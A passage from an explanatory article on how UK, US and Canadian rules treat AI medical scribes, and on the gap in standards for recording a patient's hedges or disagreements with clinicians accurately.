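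These rules are still changing. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, announced an investigation on 6 August 2026, as the law firm Mills & Reeve reports. In October, ministers accepted all the recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some administrative, record-keeping and decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Act doesn't mention AI scribes, but a scribe that only documents a visit has a good case for falling outside the Food and Drug Administration's device rules. A scribe that suggests diagnoses has a harder case, because the exemption for decision support requires, among other things, that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation. Scribes generally fall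 outside the device rules in Canada too, according to a participant in the meeting summarised by the C.D. Howe Institute.

None of this specifies how a vendor's scribe should record a hedge or a disagreement. NHS England comes closest. It warns that a scribe could mistake a patient's hypothetical statement for a confirmed diagnosis, and suggests asking suppliers whether the transcript tags each speaker. But even when every speaker is tagged correctly, the note can still present the patient's theory as the doctor's. NHS England doesn't list disagreement between patient and clinician as a risk, and it leaves organisations to define their own measures of accuracy. Ontario's evaluators sorted errors into invented, incorrect and incomplete information, with no separate category for uncertain statements recorded as fact.

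Healthwatch England wants regulators to agree national standards on clinicians' duty to check summaries, including how to do it. Those standards could require clinicians to check who made each disputed statement and how sure they were. Until then, a clinic that wants a scribe to pass tests on these points will have to write the tests into its contract.
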